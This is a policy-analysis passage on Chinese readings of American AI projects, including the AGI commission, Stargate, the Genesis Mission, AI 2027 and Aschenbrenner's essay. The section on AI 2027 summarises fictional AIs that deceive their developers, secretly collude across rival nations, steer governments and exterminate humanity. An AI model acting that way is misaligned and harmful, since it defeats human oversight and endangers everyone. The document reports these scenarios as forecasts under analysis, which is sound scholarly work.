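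The commission also proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Under its proposal, the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that obliges suppliers to fill some government orders before others.

The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition fits superintelligence better than AGI as most researchers use the term.

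Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. They quoted one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who argued that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. His argument for getting there first is close to the decisive-advantage reading, though he did not say that latecomers could never recover.

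Helberg also told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, questioned that claim. Lovely also repeated an observation from social media that the commission could have called its idea an Apollo Project but chose the name of a weapons programme.

A Chinese critic looking for proof of containment would have found better evidence in the commission's fourth recommendation, which includes a task force to study ways of "limiting China's access to and development of advanced technologies" that threaten American security. American officials usually defend chip controls as limits on what China can buy, but here an official advisory body openly proposed limiting what China could develop for itself, if only in technologies the commission considered dangerous.

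### Little reaction in Beijing

The commission published its report on 19 November 2024. The Foreign Ministry's transcripts, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024* (2024) and *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 22, 2024* (2024), contain no questions or comments about the report. Reporters asked about Taiwan, Ukraine, Gaza, visas and a trial in Hong Kong.

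Neither briefing offers an official Chinese interpretation of what was then the most explicit call for an American AGI project. The ministry may have said nothing about the report simply because nobody asked. But reporters from state outlets such as CCTV asked questions at both briefings, and the ministry could probably have arranged for one of them to raise the report if it had wanted to respond. It may have thought an advisory body's recommendations didn't merit a reply.

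China Daily covered the report nine days after it came out. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024) focused mainly on a proposal to end China's normal trade status, but also mentioned an AI initiative "to vie with China". The expert it quoted on the initiative was an American, Anthony Moretti of Robert Morris University. He said that Washington now treated almost all Chinese technology as a security threat, then discussed data collection, which has little to do with AGI. The article's one Chinese expert, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discussed only trade.

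The article's main message was that the United States looked weak. Moretti thought it was "on the defensive", perhaps because China kept advancing despite the obstacles. That judgement leaves open what Washington would do with AGI if it had it. An English-language state newspaper probably had more use for an American saying that his own country looked worried than for a Chinese scholar saying what AGI might mean for China.

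### What Stargate was

Two months later, Chinese analysts had a more concrete project to study. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Fortune (2025) reported that their three companies and MGX were the first investors, and that the technology partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm.

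OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI said this infrastructure would "secure American leadership in AI", create hundreds of thousands of jobs and help protect the security of the United States and its allies, but did not name a rival in this statement of purpose.

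Son was less restrained at the White House, where he said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that the goal after that was artificial superintelligence, according to Just Security, an American online journal of law and policy. A Chinese analyst who connected Stargate with AGI was therefore repeating what one of its main backers had said in front of the president. Trump endorsed the project at the White House, but its investors were private companies and an Abu Dhabi fund, and it had no authority to make policy.

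### The Li and Yang paper

Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang, who work on science policy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a rather different account in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and Lessons of the US 'Stargate Project' for China's AI Development"), published in the journal *World Sci-Tech R&D* in April 2025. China's Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the research project behind the paper, but that doesn't make the paper a ministry position. The project was about how to build a national system of science planning, and its project number begins with 2024, so the ministry probably commissioned it before Stargate existed.

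In their Chinese abstract, Li and Yang write that Stargate aims to speed up AGI development by closely combining government, companies and research institutes, and so to consolidate America's 技术霸主地位 (position as technological *bazhu*). *Bazhu* (霸主) means an overlord or dominant power. It shares its first character with *baquan* (hegemony) but has a less accusatory tone, and Chinese writers also use it for market leaders and sports champions. The English abstract has only "consolidating its position as a technology leader", so foreign readers who rely on it would miss the suggestion of domination.

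Li and Yang also claim that Stargate "explicitly" set goals of competition and confrontation aimed at China, and that the United States wanted to stay ahead of China and limit its influence in AI. American leadership was one of OpenAI's stated aims, but an explicit goal of confrontation is much harder to find in what the companies announced than in the commission's report, where it is easy to find.

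Other features also seem to have come from the commission. Li and Yang say Stargate has 多年期合同授权, an almost word-for-word translation of the "multiyear contracting authority" that the commission had asked Congress to grant. They say it gives AI projects the same priority as defence projects, which is what the commission's DX rating was meant to do. They also list limits on the board seats that foreign investors may hold in key companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported in November that the commission wanted to bar Chinese investors from board seats in strategic sectors. Stargate, a private data-centre company, could not do any of these things because it has no power over government contracting or investment law.

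The simplest explanation is that Li and Yang, or commentators they had read, merged the commission's proposal with the company that appeared two months later. Li and Yang never mention the commission, and their twelve references include no American document and nothing devoted to Stargate, so a reader cannot trace the description's source. They also credit the project with an ethics framework, a special agency to audit its spending and a first round of applications in health care, manufacturing, cities and finance.

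The American programme that Li and Yang describe looks a lot like a Chinese state plan. They even say that Stargate emphasises 集中力量办大事, "concentrating forces to accomplish great things", a phrase the Communist Party uses for a supposed strength of China's own system. Their focus on planning may come from writing for a ministry responsible for it. An official who relied on this paper in April 2025 would have believed that the United States already had a government-led AGI programme with the priority of a weapons project, when it actually had a recommendation from a commission and a large private investment.

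### AGI as an industrial technology

Li and Yang describe AGI as central to Stargate, using both the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the English abbreviation. They describe a system that learns for itself, understands deeply, adapts and creates, and so gradually approaches (逐步逼近) human intelligence. This is a less demanding definition than the commission's, which requires AGI to surpass the cleverest people at everything.

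They explain the goal of developing AGI as moving AI out of specialised fields into wider use across society, integrating it with the "real economy" and upgrading industry. This is close to "general-purpose AI", which the Chinese term can also mean. A Chinese writer can therefore say explicitly that America is pursuing AGI while referring to AI that improves factories and hospitals.

The dangers that Li and Yang list for China bear this out:

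- tighter controls on chips, and pressure on allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to join them
- American technical standards, for instance on data formats, that could keep Chinese products out of foreign markets
- stronger American competitors in cloud computing, security systems and self-driving cars, abroad and inside China
- AI-assisted cyberattacks and disputes over privacy rules
- a fiercer contest for skilled researchers

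None of these dangers requires anyone to build AGI. Li and Yang do not ask what would happen if the United States built it first, or whether China could then catch up. On chips, they write that Western countries impose technological blockades to contain (遏制) the rapid development of Chinese AI. But they give poor evidence for Stargate's part in this. They cite the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which came out eight days before Stargate was announced, and then say that Stargate tightened export controls further.

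Li and Yang also leave a tension in their list unresolved. American companies cannot easily deny China technology and flood the Chinese market with it at the same time. Both would be possible if Washington withheld chips while American companies sold software and services, but Li and Yang do not make that argument.

They say the United States has made AGI its core goal and given it the same priority as defence, but they do not recommend a Chinese AGI project. Instead, they recommend that China set clearer strategic goals for "artificial intelligence and other key fields". They want more money for basic research, computing centres and the national scheme that moves data processing to the west of the country, where power is cheaper. They also want universities and companies to work together as Huawei and its partners did on 5G mobile networks, and they want China to win back researchers who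 have gone abroad.

On technology itself, Li and Yang favour an "application-oriented" path (应用导向的创新路径) that joins AI to China's existing industries. They also call for safety monitoring, a larger Chinese role in writing international rules and more work with foreign open-source projects. Most of these recommendations would have been sound advice in 2023, before Stargate was publicly known. They convey little urgency, which would be surprising if Li and Yang believed that Washington was about to gain an irreversible lead.

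### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In it, he calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and describes a race that his administration intends to win (Federal Register, 2025). This time the government was in charge, through the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project.

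However, the programme's goal is to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The department is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers with decades of government research data, train AI models on that data, and let AI systems propose hypotheses, design experiments and run some of them automatically. Companies that want to build AGI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed up as partners, and progress towards AGI might help, but the programme could meet its goal without anyone building AGI.

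CSIS gives two reasons for the Genesis Mission, only one of which concerns China. The United States faces competition from China, which matches or leads it in some areas of scientific publishing, facilities and training, and research everywhere has been producing fewer breakthroughs for the money spent.

### "Little more than a political rallying point"

Two weeks after the order, Li Yan published an essay on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website that carries Chinese and American views of the relationship. Li, who probably also wrote the *Qiushi* article on distillation discussed earlier, directs technology and cyber security research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Foreign specialists widely regard that think tank as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. Li may therefore know how security officials see the United States, but was writing here for an international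 audience.

Li Yan's *America's Genesis Mission* (2025) describes Genesis as a major American effort to "solidify its dominance in AI". Li Yan argues that Washington had learned that chip embargoes and spending by its largest technology companies were not enough to stay ahead, because Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had advanced anyway. The government was therefore starting to fund the slow, unprofitable research that companies avoid. This is the hegemony reading, with China as the challenger whose progress forced the change. Li Yan treats the chip embargo as a defensive tactic that needed Genesis to complement it.

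Li Yan writes that the order names no country but is "clearly aimed at challenges from China". CSIS, an American think tank, broadly agrees about the motive. Li Yan also says in the same essay that the order acknowledges that American science lags behind China's, which is hard to reconcile with the observation that it names no country.

Most of the essay explains why Genesis cannot repeat the Manhattan Project. The wartime scientists worked in secret towards one weapon and had to solve a definite set of problems in physics and engineering. AI improves through constant revision of data, algorithms and computing, and its value lies in many uses across society. People, money and methods also cross borders now, so "no country can monopolize technology anymore". Li Yan expects a "protracted war" in which no single breakthrough decides the outcome.

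If that is right, Washington cannot win a decisive advantage. Li Yan never says whether Washington wants one, or whether pursuing one could be dangerous even if the effort is bound to fail.

Li Yan's practical objections are that Trump had cut federal research funding while betting on AI, that Genesis would draw a lot of power from an ageing grid, and that agencies, universities and companies would be reluctant to share data. None of these objections is distinctively Chinese, and CSIS also raises the problems of money and coordination. It notes that the war helped the organisers of American science in the 1940s overcome resistance. Li Yan concludes that the Manhattan label is "little more than a political rallying point", but uses American domestic politics to explain only the slogan, having already attributed the programme to the US wish for dominance.

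The order's comparison was also narrower than the one Li Yan rejects. Trump likened the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but did not promise a secret project with a single product.

### Washington as a tenant

The same month, Zhang Zhipeng argued instead in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Genesis showed the American state in retreat (Zhang 2025, *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*). Zhang wrote that in the 1940s the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, but that it now had to ask companies for access to their data and negotiate over who would own the results, which made it a "mere tenant" of the technology industry. Zhang also counted six uses of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" in the order and concluded that the programme had no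 money.

Like the domestic and commercial reading, Zhang's account puts American companies in a stronger position than the state, but Zhang doesn't claim that Trump launched Genesis to enrich them. Zhang criticizes American weakness, as China Daily's report did a year earlier, and describes a state so helpless that there would be little reason to fear it.

The tenant argument was always one-sided, because the government owns the laboratories and much of the data that make Genesis possible. The funding argument was fair in December 2025, when CSIS also found that the order relied on existing resources. It no longer held by the following summer, when the White House put federal commitments to Genesis at more than $5 billion.

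### A contest over scientific infrastructure

That figure appears in the most detailed of these Chinese accounts, *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The US Formally Launches the Genesis Mission"; Xinzhi Guanchasuo, 2026). Huxiu republished it on 6 August 2026 from Xinzhi Guanchasuo (心智观察所), a technology commentary account linked to Guancha. It covers the first Genesis awards, which the department announced on 22 July. The department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, fewer than 6%. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4.

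The commentators were most impressed by Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to design, build and run a nuclear reactor with the help of AI. It has $60 million over three years, and its goals are to work at least twice as fast as usual and to halve operating costs. Other teams will look for ways to recover critical minerals from old batteries, or search the output of particle detectors for signals too faint for people to notice.

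Xinzhi Guanchasuo's headline calls Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI age, the comparison that Li Yan had rejected. But the commentators place little emphasis on the bomb. They ask whether the United States can build the world's fastest machine for scientific discovery, and write that Genesis is not about training a bigger chatbot. They think Washington is betting that AI research systems will be the next infrastructure to change science, as telescopes changed astronomy and particle accelerators changed physics, and that whoever discovers new materials, chips and energy sources faster may gain the next round of technological advantage (下一轮科技优势).

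"Next round" is a modest phrase because it suggests that more rounds will follow, whereas a decisive advantage would end the contest. The commentators don't use the words for containment or hegemony, and they don't discuss China at all. They also don't treat Genesis as a disguised AGI project. They consider it an open question whether AI can produce new scientific concepts, as Newton and Einstein did, and they report scientists' worries that nine-month trials will push teams towards quick results.

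Their account is also easier to check than Li and Yang's because it cites the White House order, the Department of Energy's announcement and list of awards, and a report in *Science*. The awards are also evidence against some of the earlier criticism. Li Yan had warned of a centralised national platform trying to control the whole course of discovery, but universities lead three-fifths of the projects. Companies lead so few that Zhang's picture of a captive state looks exaggerated, even though Microsoft and IBM are supplying computing and services.

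Li Yan wrote for an international readership and played Genesis down, while the Guancha-linked writers addressed Chinese readers and played it up. That would fit the practice, described earlier, of telling different stories at home and abroad, but one pair of articles is weak evidence for it. The Guancha-linked writers also wrote later and had a list of funded projects, which Li Yan did not.

Chinese readers have also seen a Western writer argue against the Manhattan Project comparison. In October 2026 the business magazine Caixin published Adam Tooze (2026), *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI Race Is Not a Modern 'Manhattan Project'"). Tooze, a historian at Columbia University, objects that the analogy makes the present look tidier than it is, since AI grew out of private companies that made search engines and sold advertising. By publishing the essay, Caixin's editors showed that they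 thought the question worth discussing, but the opinion is Tooze's.

### Whether an American project would make Beijing race

Helberg justified the commission's proposal by saying that China was already racing to AGI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, came back from two weeks in China with nearly the opposite impression. His notes, *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*, describe asking people there what might cause China to "wake up" to AGI, which assumes that it had not yet done so. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the American state would be the quickest trigger, especially if its declared goal was American dominance.

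Todd inferred that calls for an AGI Manhattan Project could easily be self-defeating. An American programme would be responding to a race already under way if Helberg was right about China, but it could create the competitor that the commission feared if Todd's contacts were right.

The notes are weak evidence for such an important claim. Todd does not name the people involved, so readers cannot tell whether the suggestion came from an official, a researcher or an entrepreneur, or how many people shared it. The notes are a visitor's summary, and the conclusion about American policy is Todd's own. People willing to discuss AGI with a foreign visitor are unlikely to be typical, and some of them may have wanted Americans to hear that a state project would be a mistake. The notes do show that the idea was circulating among people in China who follow the subject. However, most of them had no answer,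 which is at least as informative as the one suggestion.

Later events only partly test these claims. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business and politics, found no signs of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, even after Beijing had begun its "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy. That counts against Helberg's claim but is weaker evidence on Todd's, because neither American project fully met the description of the trigger. Stargate was loudly announced and tied to AGI but was private, while Genesis was a government project but aimed at scientific discovery.

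Li and Yang wrongly believed that the American government was already leading an AGI programme to secure its technological dominance, and they responded with a plan for data centres, talent and industrial applications. Their response offers some evidence of how China might react to a real programme, though the leadership might react differently from two researchers. Their mistake also suggests that an American project that did not exist could still have an effect in Beijing, if enough of the people who write for officials believed it was real.

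Todd advised anyone who wanted to preserve an American lead to keep quiet and hope that nothing changed. If the government went ahead with a Manhattan Project anyway, he thought it would also need much stricter export restrictions. China's ministries would have seen those restrictions as containment, whatever they thought of the project itself.

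## AI 2027 and other American scenarios of nationalized laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released "Situational Awareness" on 4 June 2024, five months before the commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project. He predicted that the government would end up running such a project. Kannegieter (2024) calls the work a "book-sized manuscript" in *AI Timelines and National Security*. In April 2025 another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", which tells a similar story month by month.

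Both texts are private forecasts, not American policy. But they describe an American bid for a decisive advantage much more openly than the chip rules or the Genesis order do, so they are a good test of whether Chinese readers look for that aim when it is easy to find.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), officials in Washington become frightened in 2026 or 2027 as AI starts to automate skilled work. They have a government AGI project running by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Superintelligence follows by about 2030.

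Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government has to own the laboratories. He compares the relationship he envisions to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the state, the laboratories and the cloud companies. He argues that no start-up can keep its secrets from Chinese intelligence, that a chief executive should not command what would amount to a weapon, and that commercial rivals would not slow down when safety required it.

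His main claim seems partly normative, although he calls it "not normative, but descriptive". He also calls the Project the only sane option and writes in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that "the United States must win".

Aschenbrenner's essay presents China as a rival that is behind but could catch up once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He thought Chinese factories could already make adequate chips, though at two to three times worse value for money. China had also added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build larger data centres. It could steal the algorithms, or even a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories.

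In his account, the main benefit of superintelligence is military. It would compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade, and a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technology did against Iraq in 1991. Such a lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The United States would then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own. The military lead he describes meets the strict standard for decisive advantage, and the offer amounts to American primacy over everyone else, the aim alleged in the hegemony reading.

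*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later American plan for securing such a programme, credits the essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream. Events have followed the essay's political forecast less closely. A blogger's review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), found in May 2026 that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner predicted, and export controls had loosened, though some of his deadlines had not yet passed.

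### What happens in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. China's government is the first to nationalize AI research. By mid-2026, export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Party's general secretary responds by pooling the country's best researchers around DeepCent and building a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station.

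In AI 2027, the American president considers nationalizing OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, but holds off because advisers from the technology industry warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Shortly afterwards, in February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival.

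By August the White House's plans go further. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. The Pentagon also draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Chinese diplomats sound out the Americans about arms control but make no progress.

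OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to carry on, and the story splits according to its choice.

In the race ending of AI 2027, development continues. The American and Chinese AIs secretly reach an agreement and, in 2029, steer their governments into a peace deal that replaces both AIs with one jointly designed system, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

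In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the president persuades the other American companies to accept a "soft nationalization", closes the five trailing AGI projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. China starts to fear an "insurmountable lead" and considers war. Talks on a mutual slowdown fail, and the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The Americans eventually build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, and it wins the cooperation of China's weaker AI by giving it resources in deep space.

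The ending in which humanity survives is therefore also the one in which the United States wins. A Chinese reader could easily take that as a wish, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they aimed for accuracy and do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They later recommended something very different. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that their group wanted a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, by contrast, come with a case for tighter export controls. Axios also noted that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027, so a Chinese analyst would have had some reason to study it, even though it was a private forecast.

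### The first Chinese coverage

The best evidence on how Chinese readers received AI 2027 is *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a study posted online the same month as the scenario. The researchers searched Chinese news outlets, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, then used the AI search tool Deep Research to look for more. They concentrated on 4–7 April, the first days after the scenario was published, and analysed nine items.

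| Type | Item | Treatment of the US-China race | Recorded audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream media | Article by the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), also on Sina Finance and The Paper | Absent from its timeline | Unknown |
| Forum | Question on Zhihu, a site like Quora, with at least 36 answers | A main topic | 155,480 views |
| Bilibili video | Walkthrough by the user 7okis | Mostly kept | 105 views |
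| Bilibili video | First 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander | Ends before the discussion of China | 844 views |
| Personal blog | Weibo post from an account affiliated with Peking University | Brief mention | Not given |
| Personal blog | Liu Wei's long analysis | Full discussion | Not given |
| Personal blog | "A Science Fiction Article" on the site Juejin | Kept, with the theft and Taiwan | 24 views |
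| Personal blog | Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News | One joke | One like, one comment |
| Personal blog | Summary on the site Yumiok | Absent | Not given |

Xinzhiyuan's headline described a doomsday timeline in which humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The article's timeline, which does not mention China, runs from the expensive AI of late 2025 to December 2027, when humans have only a few months of control left. The article ends with critics who found the forecast unscientific.

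The bloggers disagreed about how seriously to take the scenario. The Weibo post and the Yumiok summary treated it as a serious projection, while Liu Pangpang called it 唬人 (scaremongering) but worth reading. He also added a smiling aside to the original's claim that China wakes up to AGI in mid-2026, asking whether "we" hadn't already woken up. Liu Wei discussed the theft of the American model and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, but wrote "East Big" (东大) for China. The researchers suspected that he lived abroad because his blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use in China. The Juejin post was the most faithful retelling, and the researchers thought the "science fiction" label had protected its writer.

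In the much livelier Zhihu thread, one user, Hu Yiming, described AI 2027 as part of an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in OpenAI's circles and objected to its treatment of China, especially on chips. Two others dismissed it as "semi-science fiction", and some suggested that its writers wanted to influence American policy. Another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up. Many complained of bias against China, and one asked why former OpenAI people hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants.

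In their summary, the researchers stress omission and low engagement, but the table only partly supports this. Five of the nine items at least mention the race. The Zhihu thread, one of the frankest items, had well over a hundred times the views of any other item with a known count.

### Can censorship show what Beijing thinks?

The researchers found it odd that people in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, since it describes a coup against the Party and Chinese AIs that betray it, and many Chinese write-ups left such things out. They proposed tracking this pattern over time. They would expect more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter control of discussion at home and an official line on China's AI ambitions if the leadership came to see AGI as a critical matter of national security. Free circulation could mean that the leadership did not yet see AGI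 that way.

The website may be open for more mundane reasons. Readers who commented on the study pointed out that China's firewall works from a blacklist, that new sites often stay off it for months, and that the censors had probably never heard of this one. Another commenter observed that silence would also fit a leadership that took AGI very seriously and kept its discussions off the public internet. The silence is therefore weak evidence of either indifference or alarm.

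The omissions are no easier to interpret. A Chinese blogger has good reason to leave out a coup against the Party, whatever the leadership thinks of AGI, and the researchers thought self-censorship was likely. Some cuts may not be political. The interview video stops after the first four sections, perhaps because subtitling another two hours is a lot of work. One commenter's summary of AI 2027 for a business magazine in Taiwan, where Beijing's censors have no power, also leaves out DeepCent and the theft.

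The nine items reflect fewer than nine separate decisions. Several give the report's length as 76 pages when it has 71, which suggests that the writers copied from one another. The article that appeared on two mainstream sites came from Xinzhiyuan, which ran it first on WeChat, so Xinzhiyuan probably made the cuts itself.

The shortened timelines left out the whole rivalry between the US and China, including the parts that made Washington look bad. A propagandist who wanted to prove hostile intent could have quoted the Pentagon's plan to strike Chinese data centres or the president's choice of "We win, they lose". The omission looks more like caution, or a lack of interest in geopolitics, than a state campaign. The researchers warned against reading too much into the mainstream article, and the warning applies to the rest of the sample too, since it covers only four days in April 2025. Their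 proposal could still work if someone repeated the search every year and compared AGI with other sensitive subjects.

### A doomsday without the two governments

A year later the scenario appeared in a more official outlet, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. The article, *AI末日论：真实风险还是叙事陷阱？* ("AI Doom: Real Risk or Narrative Trap?", Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), is a reporter's signed feature, not a statement of the ministry's view. The *Global Times* website carried it on 30 April 2026.

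Zhang opens in 2035, when an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world's governments and power grids. It releases biological weapons to make room for solar panels and robot factories, and keeps a few surviving humans as pets. In *AI 2027*, the killing happens in 2030, and the pets are human-like creatures engineered by the AIs. The larger change is that Zhang's Consensus-1 developed from earlier versions of itself, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues have American and Chinese AIs design it together under a treaty between their governments. Zhang's version thus omits the race that produced the disaster. Zhang draws on an article in the journal *Nature*, so some of these changes may have started there.

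The rest is a fair account of a scientific debate. Some researchers worry that a capable system with the wrong goals could make a catastrophic choice, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University says she was never a doomer but has recently become rather nervous. Gary Marcus, by contrast, sees no credible path to extinction, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face doubts that models have any notion of what is real. Zhang also cites a survey of about 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% worried about existential risk.

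The "trap" in the headline is that a distant danger may draw attention and money away from present harms, such as manipulated information, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Zhang doesn't accuse anyone of setting this trap, including American companies that could profit from fear, and attributes no aim to Washington. None of the experts quoted works at a Chinese institution.

Zhang ends with the scenario's other path, in which countries delay or avert the danger by putting more resources into regulation and safety research. This summary greatly softens the slowdown ending, in which the president takes control of most American computing power and sets out to beat China. Zhang told readers of *Science and Technology Daily* that some Americans fear AI, but did not mention that those Americans expected their government to race.

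### The "empires" essay and its editor's note

Editors did almost the opposite with the *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI empires, keeping the rivalry in and telling readers how to approach it. Huxiu republished the essay in October 2026 from the WeChat account IPP Review (IPP评论).

Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen argue that AI is an imperial technology because it depends on scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, so countries without them come to rely on those that have them. The United States has the best chips and models but a strained electricity grid, while China has power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. They doubt that the first country to reach AGI will necessarily win, and think the outcome may depend on which country can afford to keep going. They suggest that a great power can manage only two of three things at once: technological leadership, global military commitments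 and generous welfare. They attribute China's AI empire to state planning, and America's to private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls.

The editor's note objects to the word "empire" rather than to that last contrast, which a Chinese critic might have been expected to dispute because it plays down American design. The objection covers only the word's use for China today. The note's opening lines, which come before the warning about Western bias, place the Grand Canal of the Sui and Tang dynasties beside Roman roads as technologies with "imperial attributes" (帝国属性).

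With the note in place, the editors could present quite sensitive material. In its own summary, Huxiu identifies Taiwan's chip industry as a risk of war and arms control as a way to ease tension. This is a single essay on a commercial site and contains no forecast of AGI, but it shows that Chinese outlets don't always cut the US-China contest out of American writing on AI. The headline credits the essay to a former Google chief executive and Stanford scholars, which encourages readers to treat a private essay as a view from inside the American elite.

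### Intent, warning or entertainment

Most of the recorded Chinese responses to AI 2027 treated it as a forecast about technology, which some found frightening and others far-fetched. *Science and Technology Daily* used it to introduce a debate about safety, and several bloggers and video makers enjoyed it as a story. The Zhihu users who suspected a political purpose came closest to treating it as evidence of intent, but they thought the writers themselves wanted to influence American policy. None of the nine items, as the researchers describe them, presents the scenario as Washington's plan. All of this evidence comes from journalists, bloggers and internet users, so it doesn't show what officials thought of the scenario or whether they read it.

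"Situational Awareness" would have been the better text for building a case about American aims, since Aschenbrenner says outright that the United States must win and explains what it would gain. This Chinese material contains little sign of the essay. The clearest is that some Zhihu users discussing AI 2027 referred to Aschenbrenner's work, along with that of Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so at least a few Chinese readers knew the essay ten months after it appeared. A Chinese strategist's reply to its argument about military advantage would be more informative than all nine items, because the strategist would have to address whether Washington wants such a lead and what China should do about it.

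## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the language of global dominance

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, less than four months after "AI 2027" appeared. Its opening sentence, as quoted by the online newspaper Asia Times, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Chinese readers no longer had to infer this ambition from chip rules or private forecasts, though they still had to interpret the term "dominance".

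The American texts use "dominance" in more than one sense. According to the introduction to the White House's *AI Action Plan*, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", meaning the companies, developers and customers who build on the same chips and models, will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The plan's web page has "security" in place of "military". In a White House release (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology", which is mostly a matter of market share. In his epigraph to the plan, Trump uses the word more broadly, calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative without confining it to markets.

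The plan contains more than 90 federal actions under three "pillars", which the government's online version of *America's AI Action Plan* sets out:

- **Innovation:** remove regulation, encourage open models that anyone can download and run, spread AI through industry, government and the armed forces, and invest in research on understanding and controlling AI systems.
- **Infrastructure:** speed up permits for chip factories and energy projects, strengthen the electricity grid, train workers and build secure data centres for the military and intelligence agencies.
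- **Diplomacy and security:** export American AI to allies and partners, counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, enforce chip controls more strictly and persuade other countries to adopt similar ones.

None of the plan's headings mentions AGI. The third pillar affects China most directly, because in it the White House says it wants to turn America's current lead into "an enduring global alliance" while preventing adversaries from "free-riding" on American work.

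### Shanghai, three days later

On 26 July Li Qiang, China's premier, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said global AI governance was fragmented and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also offered to work with other countries on open-source software and hardware.

Premier Li Qiang did not name the United States. *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, a Reuters report, describes his warning that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies as an apparent allusion to American efforts to hold China back. News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*, an archived news report, adds that he listed a shortage of AI chips and limits on talent exchange among the difficulties. Chinese listeners would have known whose policies he meant, but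 he did not say that Washington intended to make AI exclusive.

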